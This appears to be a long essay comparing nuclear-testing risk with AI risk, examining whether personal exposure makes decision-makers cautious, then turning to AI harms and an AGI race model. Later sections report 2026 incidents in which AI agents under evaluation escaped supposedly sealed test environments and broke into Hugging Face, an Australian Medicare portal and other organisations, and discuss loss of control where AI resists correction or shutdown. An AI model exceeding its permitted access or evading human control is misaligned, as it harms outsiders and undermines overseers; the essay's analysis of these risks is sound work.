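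Being able to test underground was not enough to make governments do it. France went back to open-air tests when it moved from Algeria to Polynesia in 1966. China carried out its first underground test in 1969 but continued open-air tests until 1980. Drilling shafts is slow and expensive, so without complaints about fallout a weapons agency had little reason to test underground. The moratorium of 1958 is also hard to explain by technical progress alone, because the three nuclear powers stopped all tests for almost three years when underground methods were new and simulation was primitive.

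The two explanations are therefore more convincing together. Public pressure gave governments a reason to end open-air tests, and being able to continue testing underground made it easier for them to agree. The end of the Cold War probably did more than protest to end underground testing in the 1990s, except at Semipalatinsk.

### The ban treaty and the threat of new tests

Nihon Hidankyo, the national organisation of Japan's atomic bomb survivors, received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024. Its members' testimony helped bring about the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans testing, possessing and using nuclear weapons. Japan has not joined the treaty, and Hidankyo and two other groups have since presented the government with more than 3 million signatures urging it to do so, according to *Joint Presentation of 3 Million+ Signatures Urging Japan to Join the TPNW*.

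Article 6 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires each member to give medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people in its jurisdiction whom nuclear weapons or tests have harmed, and to take steps to clean up contaminated land. Article 7 makes members that have used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for helping the affected members. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so Russia has no obligation under the treaty to help Kazakhstan, a member, care for the victims of Soviet tests.

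The treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026 and was due to end on 4 December. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that the treaty has 75 members and that delegates were working on a five-year action plan. Helping victims and cleaning up land were on the agenda, according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026). Vietnam wanted survivors' testimony to be central to the public case for the treaty, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Without money from the states that did the testing, the members will have to pay for any assistance themselves or find other donors.

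The possibility of new American tests has returned. On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Hidankyo had already sent a protest letter to the American embassy in Tokyo, calling the order "utterly unacceptable", and downwinders in the American West objected too. Dina Titus, who represents Las Vegas in Congress, promised a bill to block explosive testing. People near the Nevada site are much better placed to resist than they were in 1951, because they now number in the millions, know what fallout did, and have heard about the plan before the first explosion.

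## Whether personal exposure makes decision-makers more cautious

Petitions, lawsuits and elections gave officials a personal stake in preventing harm to other people. A more direct way to create that stake is to expose an official, or someone he loves, to the same harm. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that a ruler can decide on war lightly because he gives up none of his banquets or hunts. If Kant was right, officials who share a danger should take more care.

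### Legislators with sons of draft age

The best evidence that personal exposure makes decision-makers more cautious comes from votes on conscription in the US Congress. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) compared legislators with draft-age sons to legislators with daughters of the same age. Parents don't choose whether a child is a boy, so the two groups should have voted alike unless the danger to sons affected how their parents voted.

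McGuirk and colleagues found 248 votes related to conscription between 1917 and 1974, which includes both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. For 140 of them they could establish which side favoured the draft. They then traced the families of 2,287 legislators through census records, obituaries and biographies. The upper age limit varied between proposals, from 25 to 45, so the same legislator could have a son at risk in one vote and not in the next.

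Legislators with a draft-age son supported conscription in 56 per cent of votes, compared with 63 per cent for those with a draft-age daughter and no draft-age son. After adjusting for how many children and sons each legislator had, the gap was between 7 and 11 percentage points. For comparison, belonging to the president's party was associated with an increase of about 11 points in support.

Legislators' support for conscription recovered once their sons were too old to be drafted. A legislator was about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it a year after their youngest son passed the upper age limit than a year before. There was no such change when daughters passed the same age. If having a son at risk had simply taught legislators more about the costs of war, their opposition should have lasted longer.

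The danger that influenced these votes was fairly small. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man registered for the draft had about a 0.2 per cent chance of dying in battle. Some legislators may also have wanted to spare their sons years in uniform, or to avoid the trouble of getting them out of service. Opposing the draft could also hurt legislators politically. During the First World War, when conscription was popular, those with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election.

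I find this convincing evidence that exposure can change official decisions, but it doesn't settle how officials behave when they are in danger themselves. Here the legislators' sons were at risk, and many parents would accept a risk for themselves that they wouldn't accept for a son. The effect was also narrow, since legislators with draft-age sons sided with the hawks as often as anyone else on votes unrelated to the draft. They may have wanted the same wars, as long as other people's sons fought them.

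Voting against conscription could also be risky. In August 1941 the House of Representatives voted 203 to 202 to extend conscripts' service by 18 months. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later. If a few more members had had sons of draft age, the House might have rejected the extension and left the army much weaker. McGuirk and colleagues calculate that if every legislator had been exposed, 30 of the 88 votes in which a majority backed conscription would have gone the other way. One of these was on a 1970 attempt to end the draft, which would have passed. Whether those reversals would have been improvements depends on whether legislators had been giving too little weight to soldiers' lives.

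### Leaders who had been in combat

A head of state who fought in a war faced the danger long before he took office, so any caution he has comes from memory. Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004 and examined which of them started military disputes with other countries.

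Horowitz and Stam estimate that a leader with no military service had about a 12 per cent chance of starting a dispute in a given year, compared with 18 per cent for a leader who had served without seeing combat and 13 per cent for a combat veteran. They suggest that service makes people comfortable with the use of force, while combat teaches them its consequences. On these figures, combat roughly cancels the effect of military service, but doesn't make leaders more cautious than those who never served.

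In the raw data, leaders who were combat veterans started disputes in about 22 per cent of observations, compared with 14 per cent for leaders who had never served. The gap disappears only after adjusting for factors such as the power of each leader's country, and it persists in autocracies and military regimes. Horowitz and Stam attribute this partly to selection, since such regimes tend to promote the officers who came out of combat more aggressive.

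Former rebels fit the hypothesis worst. They had usually faced worse odds than soldiers in a regular army, yet as leaders they were 58 per cent more likely to start a dispute than leaders with no rebel past. People who join a rebellion are probably unusually willing to take risks already. The Cambridge University Press blog, drawing on this research, adds that someone who survives a rebellion, and perhaps gains power by it, has reason to think he will succeed again.

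Some evidence from armed groups suggests that personal exposure can make leaders less cautious. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports that militant groups commit more than twice as many attacks when their leaders have combat experience, while military training without combat experience is associated with fewer deaths. The higher number of attacks could reflect skill as much as willingness, because a leader who has fought knows how to organise an attack.

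### Choosing risks for other people

Experiments can vary who bears a risk while keeping everything else the same. In *The Role of Responsibility in Strategic Risk-Taking*, Charness and Jackson (2007) had students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play a game with a safe option that always paid 8 and a risky option that paid 9 if the other player also chose it and 1 otherwise. In one version, students played only for themselves. In the other, each student had a silent, anonymous partner who received the same payoff as the student.

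Students chose the risky option 61 per cent of the time when playing for themselves and 44 per cent when a partner's money was also at stake. Of the 48 students who played both versions, 32 made similar choices in each, 14 were more careful with a partner and 2 were less careful. The difference is borderline significant on a conservative test that counts each student once. Being careful also cost money, because the pairs missed the higher payoff more often. However, the student who decided always shared the outcome, which officials in weapons programs seldom did.

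The wider literature is mixed on whether people take more or less risk for others than for themselves. In *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no difference on average. People were more cautious for others in medical choices and less cautious in personal ones, such as whether to ask someone out. With money, they took more risk for others when the choice was about gains and less when it was about losses.

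Decisions about radiation are more like the medical choices than like asking someone out, which is mildly encouraging. But the extra caution in medical choices appeared only when the choice was about losses, so an official who sees a test as a chance to gain a better weapon may not feel it. Batteux and colleagues think accountability also matters. In one investment experiment they cite, people took more risk with others' money unless they had to answer for their decisions.

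### Disbelief in the danger

Several people who ran weapons programs were themselves exposed to the hazards and went ahead anyway. Such cases are well known because something went wrong or nearly did, while an exposed official who quietly called off a test left little record. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often personal exposure fails to make decision-makers cautious, but they help explain how it fails.

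On 1 May 1962, the French armed forces minister, Pierre Messmer, and the minister for scientific research, Gaston Palewski, went to In Ekker in the Algerian Sahara to watch the underground nuclear test Béryl. They had good reason to feel safe, because engineers had dug a curved tunnel that the explosion was supposed to seal. The tunnel didn't seal in time, and a radioactive cloud escaped from the mountain and drifted over the spectators, who fled and then had to wash off the contamination. Nine soldiers at an isolated post received an estimated 0.6 sievert each. Palewski died of leukaemia in 1984 and blamed the test, though nobody can know whether it caused his illness.

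The ministers' presence at Béryl is mainly evidence of how small they thought the danger was. People who expect an accident stay away if they can, so the officials who attend tend to be those who trust the engineers. In the inequality, someone who believes p is close to zero goes ahead whatever his cost share.

Decision-makers can also disbelieve in a danger because someone has studied it carefully, as happened before the Trinity test of 1945. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, in a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe checked the idea and concluded that it couldn't happen, because the hot air would lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could replace it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the best-known analysis in August 1946, a year after the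 test. Even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they found that the energy losses exceeded the gains by a factor of at least 1.6, though they recommended further work.

The scientists at Trinity would have died with everyone else if Bethe had been wrong to conclude that the bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on the question on the eve of the test, but that doesn't suggest he was worried. The scientists turned out to be right. Their exposure gave them a reason to check the physics, but it couldn't make the physics any more certain. Nine years later, able people at the same laboratory missed an important lithium-7 reaction in the Bravo bomb.

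Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, said in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped the work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been greater than about three in a million. Bethe denied that anyone had ever calculated such a probability. But the number illustrates how little personal exposure restrains a decision-maker when a catastrophe is unlikely. For Compton himself, three in a million was about the chance an American then had of dying on the roads in a week, while for a world of 2.3 billion people it meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Someone who thought only of his own safety could have accepted a much larger chance, so if Compton meant what he said, his limit came from concern for other people.

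### People who are used to danger

Louis Slotin, a physicist at Los Alamos, took risks in his experiments even though he understood the danger very well. He measured how close a plutonium core was to starting a chain reaction by lowering a half-shell of beryllium over it. Spacers would have stopped the shell from closing completely, but Slotin removed them and held it open with a screwdriver. His colleague Harry Daghlian had died in September 1945 after an accident with the same core, and Fermi reportedly warned Slotin that he would be dead within a year if he carried on like that.

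On 21 May 1946 Slotin's screwdriver slipped. He knocked the shell away, but he had already received a fatal dose, and he died nine days later. He had come close to being decision-maker, beneficiary and exposed person at once, yet he still skipped an easy precaution. He had done the experiment many times without harm, which probably made it feel safer than it was. Seven other people were in the room, so his confidence endangered them too.

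One of those seven was Alvin Graves, a physicist who was standing just behind Slotin. He received a dose of perhaps 2 to 4 sieverts, became seriously ill and recovered. Graves later directed American nuclear tests, and as scientific director of the 1954 series he had authority over the decision to fire Bravo. He reportedly dismissed fears about fallout as the invention of malingerers. Surviving radiation sickness didn't make him anxious about radiation, though this is only one case and he may have thought the same before 1946.

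The commanders were again at risk themselves during the Bravo test. Their ships were some 30 miles from the explosion, and fallout began to land on them within about two hours. The crews went below deck and the ships sailed south at full speed, while the people of Rongelap waited two days to be evacuated. Exposure made the commanders act quickly to protect themselves and their crews once the danger was obvious, but it hadn't made them postpone the test when the forecast worsened.

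The responses to these accidents are a better argument that exposure makes decision-makers more cautious. Los Alamos continued assembling cores by hand after Daghlian's death, but after Slotin's it stopped and built machines that operators ran from about a quarter of a mile away. France waited almost eleven months after Béryl before its next underground test. Uranium miners waited decades for a comparable response. Part of the reason must be that Slotin's injury was immediate and its cause beyond doubt, but it also matters that the laboratory had lost one of its own scientists.

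### Pride and deadlines

Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the Soviet Union's strategic rocket forces, was at the Baikonur launch site in October 1960 for the first flight of the R-16, an intercontinental missile. Its fuel and oxidiser were both poisonous and ignited on contact. On 23 October, with the tanks already full, an electrical fault broke some of the seals that kept the propellants out of the engines. The safe course was to drain the missile and send it back for repair, but that would have caused a long delay, and Soviet leaders wanted a launch before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. Nedelin and the engineers decided to repair the missile on the pad, fully fuelled.

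On the evening of 24 October Nedelin sat on a chair about 20 metres from the missile to hurry the work along. When someone suggested he move away, he reportedly said he was an officer and asked what he had to fear. A switch had been left in the wrong position, and when technicians reset it, the second-stage engine fired into the full tank below. The explosion and fire killed Nedelin and probably about a hundred others. The government announced that he had died in a plane crash.

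Nedelin knew that the propellants were deadly and that the missile was faulty, but he did not know that the switch could start the engine. His own exposure seems to have made the disaster worse. Dozens of people stood near the pad unnecessarily, and a junior officer could hardly take shelter while Nedelin, a marshal, sat in the open. Mikhail Yangel, the missile's chief designer, survived because he had gone to a bunker to smoke.

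Igor Kurchatov took a similar risk at Mayak early in 1949. Corrosion had damaged the tubes that held the uranium in the plant's first reactor. The Soviet Union had almost no spare uranium, so workers had to pull tens of thousands of irradiated pieces out of the reactor and sort the sound ones from the damaged ones. Kurchatov, the country's leading nuclear physicist, understood the danger and joined in the sorting himself. Efim Slavsky, a manager at the plant, later said that Kurchatov might have died if he had stayed until the end.

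Sharing the danger probably made it easier for Kurchatov to ask others to face it. Decision-makers may also see pride in sharing the danger as a benefit, as perhaps did the officers who volunteered to stand close to explosions in Nevada. If so, personal exposure increases both the risk and the benefit they weigh.

Personal exposure to a hazard restrains an official only if he fears the hazard more than he fears punishment from his superiors for delay. Suppose a manager under Beria thinks that going ahead gives him a 2 per cent chance of a fatal dose, and that stopping gives him a 10 per cent chance of being shot. Fear for his own life would lead him to go ahead.

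### Leaders under the threat of nuclear war

Once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, the leaders who could start a nuclear war lived in its most obvious targets. If exposure to a shared catastrophic risk makes leaders careful, it should have done so in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Several people who took part in the Cuban missile crisis said they were afraid. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, recalled wondering on Saturday 27 October whether he would live to see another Saturday. President Kennedy afterwards put the odds of war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy during the crisis that he had taken part in two wars and knew how they ended, a passage Horowitz and Stam quote at the start of their paper. Kennedy had nearly died in combat in 1943 and had lost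 a brother in the Second World War, and Khrushchev had lost a son in it.

When people described what they had feared, they mostly spoke of others. Khrushchev told the American editor Norman Cousins that of course he had been scared during the Cuban missile crisis, and went on to talk about what would have happened to his country and everyone else's. Robert Kennedy wrote that the thought of children dying disturbed his brother most. People may be reluctant to admit that they feared for themselves, so this testimony probably understates personal fear. A leader also probably could not separate fear for himself from fear for others, since the same bombs would have killed him, his family and much of the country he governed.

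Fidel Castro is the clearest counterexample. He led the island the United States might have invaded, so he was at least as exposed as anyone else. On 26 October he wrote to Khrushchev urging him to strike the United States with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded. Thirty years later he told McNamara that he had expected Cuba to be destroyed if that happened. Horowitz and Stam name him as an example of a former rebel who took risks in office. He also believed an invasion would end his revolution in any case, so he had less to lose by escalating than the other two leaders.

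Khrushchev was cautious only at the end of the Cuban missile crisis. He had sent the missiles to Cuba in secret, apparently without expecting that this might lead to war within weeks. Like the spectators at the Béryl nuclear test, he had underestimated the danger he was exposed to. His exposure seems to have restrained him after the crisis had made the danger vivid, but by then the two countries were relying partly on luck to avoid war.

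Governments also tried to reduce their leaders' exposure. The United States built bunkers for senior officials inside Mount Weather in Virginia and for Congress beneath a hotel in West Virginia, and Britain built one in old quarries at Corsham. If leaders were cautious mainly because they feared for their own lives, a good shelter should have made them bolder. Kennedy had a bunker a short helicopter flight away and was still careful. This is only weak evidence that he feared for more than himself, because he had little reason to think any shelter would survive a direct hit. A shelter also would not necessarily have saved the people he cared about. According to one story, Chief Justice Earl Warren handed back his evacuation pass when he learned that his wife would not get one.

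The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to some precautions, including a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow in 1963, but fear of nuclear war did not stop the arms race. The United States went from about 25,000 nuclear warheads in 1962 to about 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet Union went from roughly 3,000 in 1962 to about 40,000 in 1986. Leaders on both sides could believe that more weapons made an attack on them less likely, so the build-up doesn't prove that they were indifferent to the danger. Two governments can sincerely fear a catastrophic risk they share and still add to it for decades, because each thinks it is making itself safer.

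The Korean War offers a rough comparison with the Cuban missile crisis, because American leaders were in much less personal danger. The Soviet Union had few atomic bombs between 1950 and 1953, and its bombers could barely reach the United States. Truman didn't use nuclear weapons, even when Chinese troops were driving his army back. He had to consider America's allies in Europe and the risk of a wider war, and he was reluctant to kill so many civilians again. Those reasons still applied in 1962, so it is hard to say how much Kennedy's own danger added to them.

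## Which AI risks reach the people who decide

Most harms from artificial intelligence are shared less evenly than the danger of nuclear war was. The decision-makers are mainly the executives of the companies that build the most capable models and the officials who could restrain them. The companies' investors, staff and customers are among those who benefit. Who is exposed depends on the harm. It may be a worker paid to read violent text or a family living near a data centre's generators, but a complete loss of human control over AI would expose everyone, including the executives.

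### Data workers and neighbours

In late 2021 OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama to label passages of text for a toxic-language filter. Workers in Nairobi read descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture. Billy Perrigo, who investigated the project for TIME in 2023, found that they took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said its rate also covered managers, buildings and other costs. All four workers he interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred.

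The medical evidence comes from a related group in the same city, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama. A Kenyan psychiatrist assessed 144 of them for a lawsuit against Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, and classed about four-fifths as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder. They had volunteered for the assessment and were suing, so the figure can't be applied to moderators in general. Like the uranium miners, these workers were paid to do hazardous work but had little control over the hazard.

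Data centres put another group at risk, the people who live near them. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI opened one in south-west Memphis, Tennessee, a few miles from the mostly Black neighbourhood of Boxtown, and powered it partly with gas turbines that had no air-pollution permit. Opponents counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs the next spring. The company and local officials said temporary turbines needed no permit in their first year, and the county approved 15 in July 2025. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. City tests in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they did not measure ozone, the main harmful gas in smog. There is better evidence that residents were exposed to pollution than that it made them ill.

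### Tests that reached outsiders

AI companies test their models for dangerous skills before release, often with the usual safeguards switched off, in computer environments that are supposed to be sealed. In 2026, several such tests of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) reached real organisations.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an AI agent had broken into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose model it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and that it had been testing their hacking ability at the time. The models had also got into four accounts on other services, and OpenAI said it would notify the owners.

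Hugging Face did much of the cleanup. It rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and advised its users to replace their access tokens. Commercial AI models' safety filters blocked its attempts to analyse the attack, so it had to use an openly available model. OpenAI had reduced its own models' refusals for the test. Some of the consequences did fall on OpenAI, which tightened its controls afterwards and accepted slower research.

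OpenAI acknowledged in a later technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out, so their review did not cover warning signs from weeks earlier.

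The Australian government heard about a breach of its own after a much longer delay. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff didn't see the email until the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

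OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and that probably explains some of it. But Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that after OpenAI began monitoring its tests in real time, it notified the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. The government's own systems had also missed the Medicare breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

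The agent had obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Most of the burden was the time public servants spent confirming the breach, setting up a taskforce and arranging to move the data to a safer site.

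The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic, another AI developer, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had got into three real organisations, in incidents that began in April. In the most serious case, the models reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's working data. Another incident affected 15 outside systems, including one that belonged to a security firm. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines could reach the internet.

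| Organisation affected | When agents got in | When the developer found out | When the developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | July | By 21 July; it had already noticed |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Three organisations, unnamed | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one still out of reach on 30 July |

### How far the comparison with fallout goes

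The affected organisations were in much the same position as Utah ranchers downwind of nuclear tests. Nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk, and the companies running the tests wanted the results and held most of the evidence. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and might never have found out without its review. Anthropic's staff wrongly believed their test was sealed, much as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb misjudged how lithium-7 would react.

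The harm from these intrusions was very different from the harm caused by nuclear fallout. It was easier to repair, since Hugging Face could replace its credentials but nobody could remove the iodine from a child's thyroid. It was also easier to trace, because computer logs tied each intrusion to a particular model and nobody had to look for a few extra cases among hundreds of ordinary ones. Nobody chose the victims for being remote or powerless. One was a national government, which within five months had accepted a review's proposals for compulsory reporting of such incidents, whereas downwinders waited almost four decades for their compensation law.

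Some of these tests were also precautions, since a company can't protect the public from its model without knowing what the model can do. This defence is stronger for the tests of hacking skill than for the Medicare breach, where the agent's task was to look up health spending.

Whether officials skipped easy precautions has indicated their own share of the harm better than whether they went ahead. Anthropic lists several precautions that could have helped, such as checking every connection before the test and reading the logs during it. It says it didn't know the connection was open, so the omission looks more like carelessness than a decision to let strangers bear a known risk. OpenAI has less of an excuse, because it had warning signs.

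How careful a company is can still depend on who would be hurt. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that companies invest too little in preventing harm to people who aren't their customers. Their example is a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people inside. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its tests. It had a good reason to leave them off, but as a result its customers had a protection that the three organisations lacked.

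HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news article, reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences and that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation doesn't show that no crime took place. The Australian government plans a new regulator and is considering an offence of failing to prevent AI models from breaking the law.

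### A danger that includes the developers

Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer correct or shut them down. At worst, everyone dies or humanity permanently loses control over the future. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 per cent. He observed that a developer could personally suffer very great harm, though any single decision might add only a little to the total risk.

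If a program has a 10 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 800 million. A decision-maker who cares only about himself counts just 0.1 of a death, his own risk of dying, which is one eight-billionth of the total. He still has more reason for caution than Lewis Strauss had in Washington in 1954, because he could die too, and few people would accept a one in ten chance of dying for a pay rise. But he would go ahead for any benefit he valued at more than a tenth of what he values his life.

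Carlsmith's observation weakens even that restraint. Suppose releasing one model adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk. That is 8 million expected deaths, but a selfish decision-maker counts only his own share, 0.001 of a death. At $10 million a life, roughly the value implied by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's example of a reasonable safety cost, the added risk costs him $10,000 and everyone together $80 trillion. A founder who expects to make a billion dollars would hardly notice $10,000. Each of a hundred such releases could look worthwhile to him at the time, but together they would bring the total risk to nearly 10 per cent.

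A decision-maker's concern for others changes the result far more than his own exposure does. At the original 10 per cent risk, a man who values 50 relatives and friends as much as himself counts about 5 expected deaths instead of 0.1. If he also gives every stranger a millionth of the weight he gives himself, he adds another 800 weighted deaths.

### Who the experts think is vulnerable

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. After each round they see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can revise their own.

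On a scale of 1 to 5, the experts mostly rated the vulnerability of AI users and the affected public at 4 or 5, that of AI developers at 3 or 4, and that of the companies that supply computing power and data at 2. Their ratings of responsibility for dealing with the risks were nearly the reverse. For most risks, they gave 4 or 5 to developers of general-purpose models and the bodies that govern AI, and 2 or 3 to the affected public. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a moral hazard, though they note that it is normal in industries such as aviation, where mandatory standards and liability help compensate for it.

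The ratings are good evidence of what these specialists think about AI harms as a whole, but weaker evidence about loss of control. Saeri and colleagues attribute the developers' scores to their exposure to lawsuits, lost reputation and regulation. These are dangers to a company, and the experts weren't rating an executive's own chance of being killed. The threshold for "catastrophic" harm was about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which most executives would survive. The experts estimated a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause harm on that scale within five years if AI companies carried on as they were, and about 12 per cent with cost-effective precautions.

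The panel may lean towards concern. Some members nominated themselves, most rated only risks in their own field, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. Members disagreed most about the extreme outcomes.

### Is AI unusual?

AI's extreme risk, a loss of control, would threaten the people who decide to build the system as well as everyone else. Mine owners, by contrast, don't usually breathe the same air as their miners. Nuclear war also threatened the people who could start it, but governments could build bombs for decades without a war because somebody had to decide to attack. A loss of control might follow from building the system, even if nobody wanted to harm anyone. The fear that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere is a closer precedent, but Hans Bethe could dismiss it with a calculation, and nobody has a comparable one for advanced AI.

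Wealth would protect decision-makers better in some AI disasters than in others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the New Yorker in 2016 that he kept guns, gold and gas masks, and had land in California he could fly to. In 2023 he said that none of his preparations would help if advanced AI went wrong. That seems right if people lost control of AI completely. In a smaller disaster, such as an engineered epidemic or a long power cut, a remote house and a private doctor could help a great deal, so the risk would be shared much less equally.

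The gains are unequal too. The Delphi experts rated the concentration of power and wealth among AI's owners as one of the five most severe risks. This would not harm the owners, or not in a way they would notice. Personal benefits could also offset a decision-maker's fear of dying. An ageing executive who believes that AI will cure most diseases might accept a 10 per cent risk of death that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse, and his decision would impose that risk on both of them.

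Exposure to a risk restrains only people who believe in the danger. Forecasters in earlier tournaments, which Saeri and colleagues cite for comparison, put the chance of AI killing some 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. Someone who took 0.01 per cent as his own chance of dying would see it as roughly equal to an American's risk of dying on the roads in a year. Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, dismisses the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. But Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies have kept building more capable models since, so disbelief can't fully explain the lack of restraint.

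## Whether shared catastrophic risk restrains an AI race

One explanation for why the heads of AI companies keep building what they have warned against is that each expects the others to continue regardless. By this reasoning, a company head who stopped would give up the gains from winning the race without becoming any safer.

### How the danger cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this explanation into a mathematical model. Two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people do. V is the value of the prize, I is the leader's investment, and S is the share of the prize that goes to the follower, the country that comes second. Deployment is safe with probability q. If it goes wrong, each country suffers a loss of D. On average the leader gets

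(1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

and the follower gets

SqV − (1 − q)D

Both expect to lose (1 − q)D, because the disaster would reach them whoever deployed the AI. The term therefore drops out when a country compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)q)

The size of the disaster has no effect on this threshold. It does affect whether deployment is worth the risk in the first place, since the leader expects a net gain only if

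V > (I + (1 − q)D) / ((1 − S)q)

Suppose the investment is 1, the winner takes everything (S = 0) and deployment has an even chance of being safe (q = 0.5). The table gives the value the prize must exceed in each case.

| | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | 2 | 2 |
| The leader expects a net gain | 12 | 102 |
| The two countries together expect a net gain | 22 | 202 |

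If the prize is worth 6 and D is 10, the leader expects to lose 3 and the follower expects to lose 5. Each country would rather lead, so one of them deploys an AI that it expects to leave it worse off. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the suicide region. A bigger disaster widens this region by turning deployments that would have been worth the risk into losing ones. It doesn't make anyone deploy sooner, because the race still begins at 2.

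Tan's proof that the region exists needs a correction. The condition printed there contains V, although neither threshold depends on V. Setting the first threshold below the second and rearranging gives

D > IS / ((1 − 2S)(1 − q))

for any S below one half. When the winner takes everything, the right-hand side is zero, so any shared loss at all creates a suicide region. If the follower kept a fifth of the prize in the example, D would have to exceed about 0.67. Tan also subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order when showing that the gap grows with D, but the conclusion stands.

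Racing also reduces safety by leaving less time for safety research. In the model, q rises with the length of that research. If waiting raised q from 0.5 to 0.75, deployment would be worth the risk to the leader for a prize of about 4.7 instead of 12.

### When each side thinks itself safer

A country that thinks itself safer than its rival has a further reason to hurry, because it expects a disaster to be more likely if the rival goes first. With S = 0, its threshold for racing falls to

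(I − D(q_self − q_rival)) / q_self

With D at 10, if a country gives itself a 50 per cent chance of deploying safely and its rival 45 per cent, the smallest prize it will race for falls from 2 to 1. With D at 100, a gap of one percentage point between the two estimates brings that minimum to zero, so the country would deploy even if the prize were worthless. In this case, the prospect of a larger disaster speeds up the race. Both sides can believe they are the safer one, though at most one of them can be right. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

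The reasoning isn't foolish. If somebody is certain to deploy, everyone is better off if the safest developer does it.

### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a liability that only the leader pays, so it doesn't cancel out. A developer would pay a deposit in advance and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D is enough to delay deployment until the two countries together expect a gain. In the example, that happens at a prize of 22.

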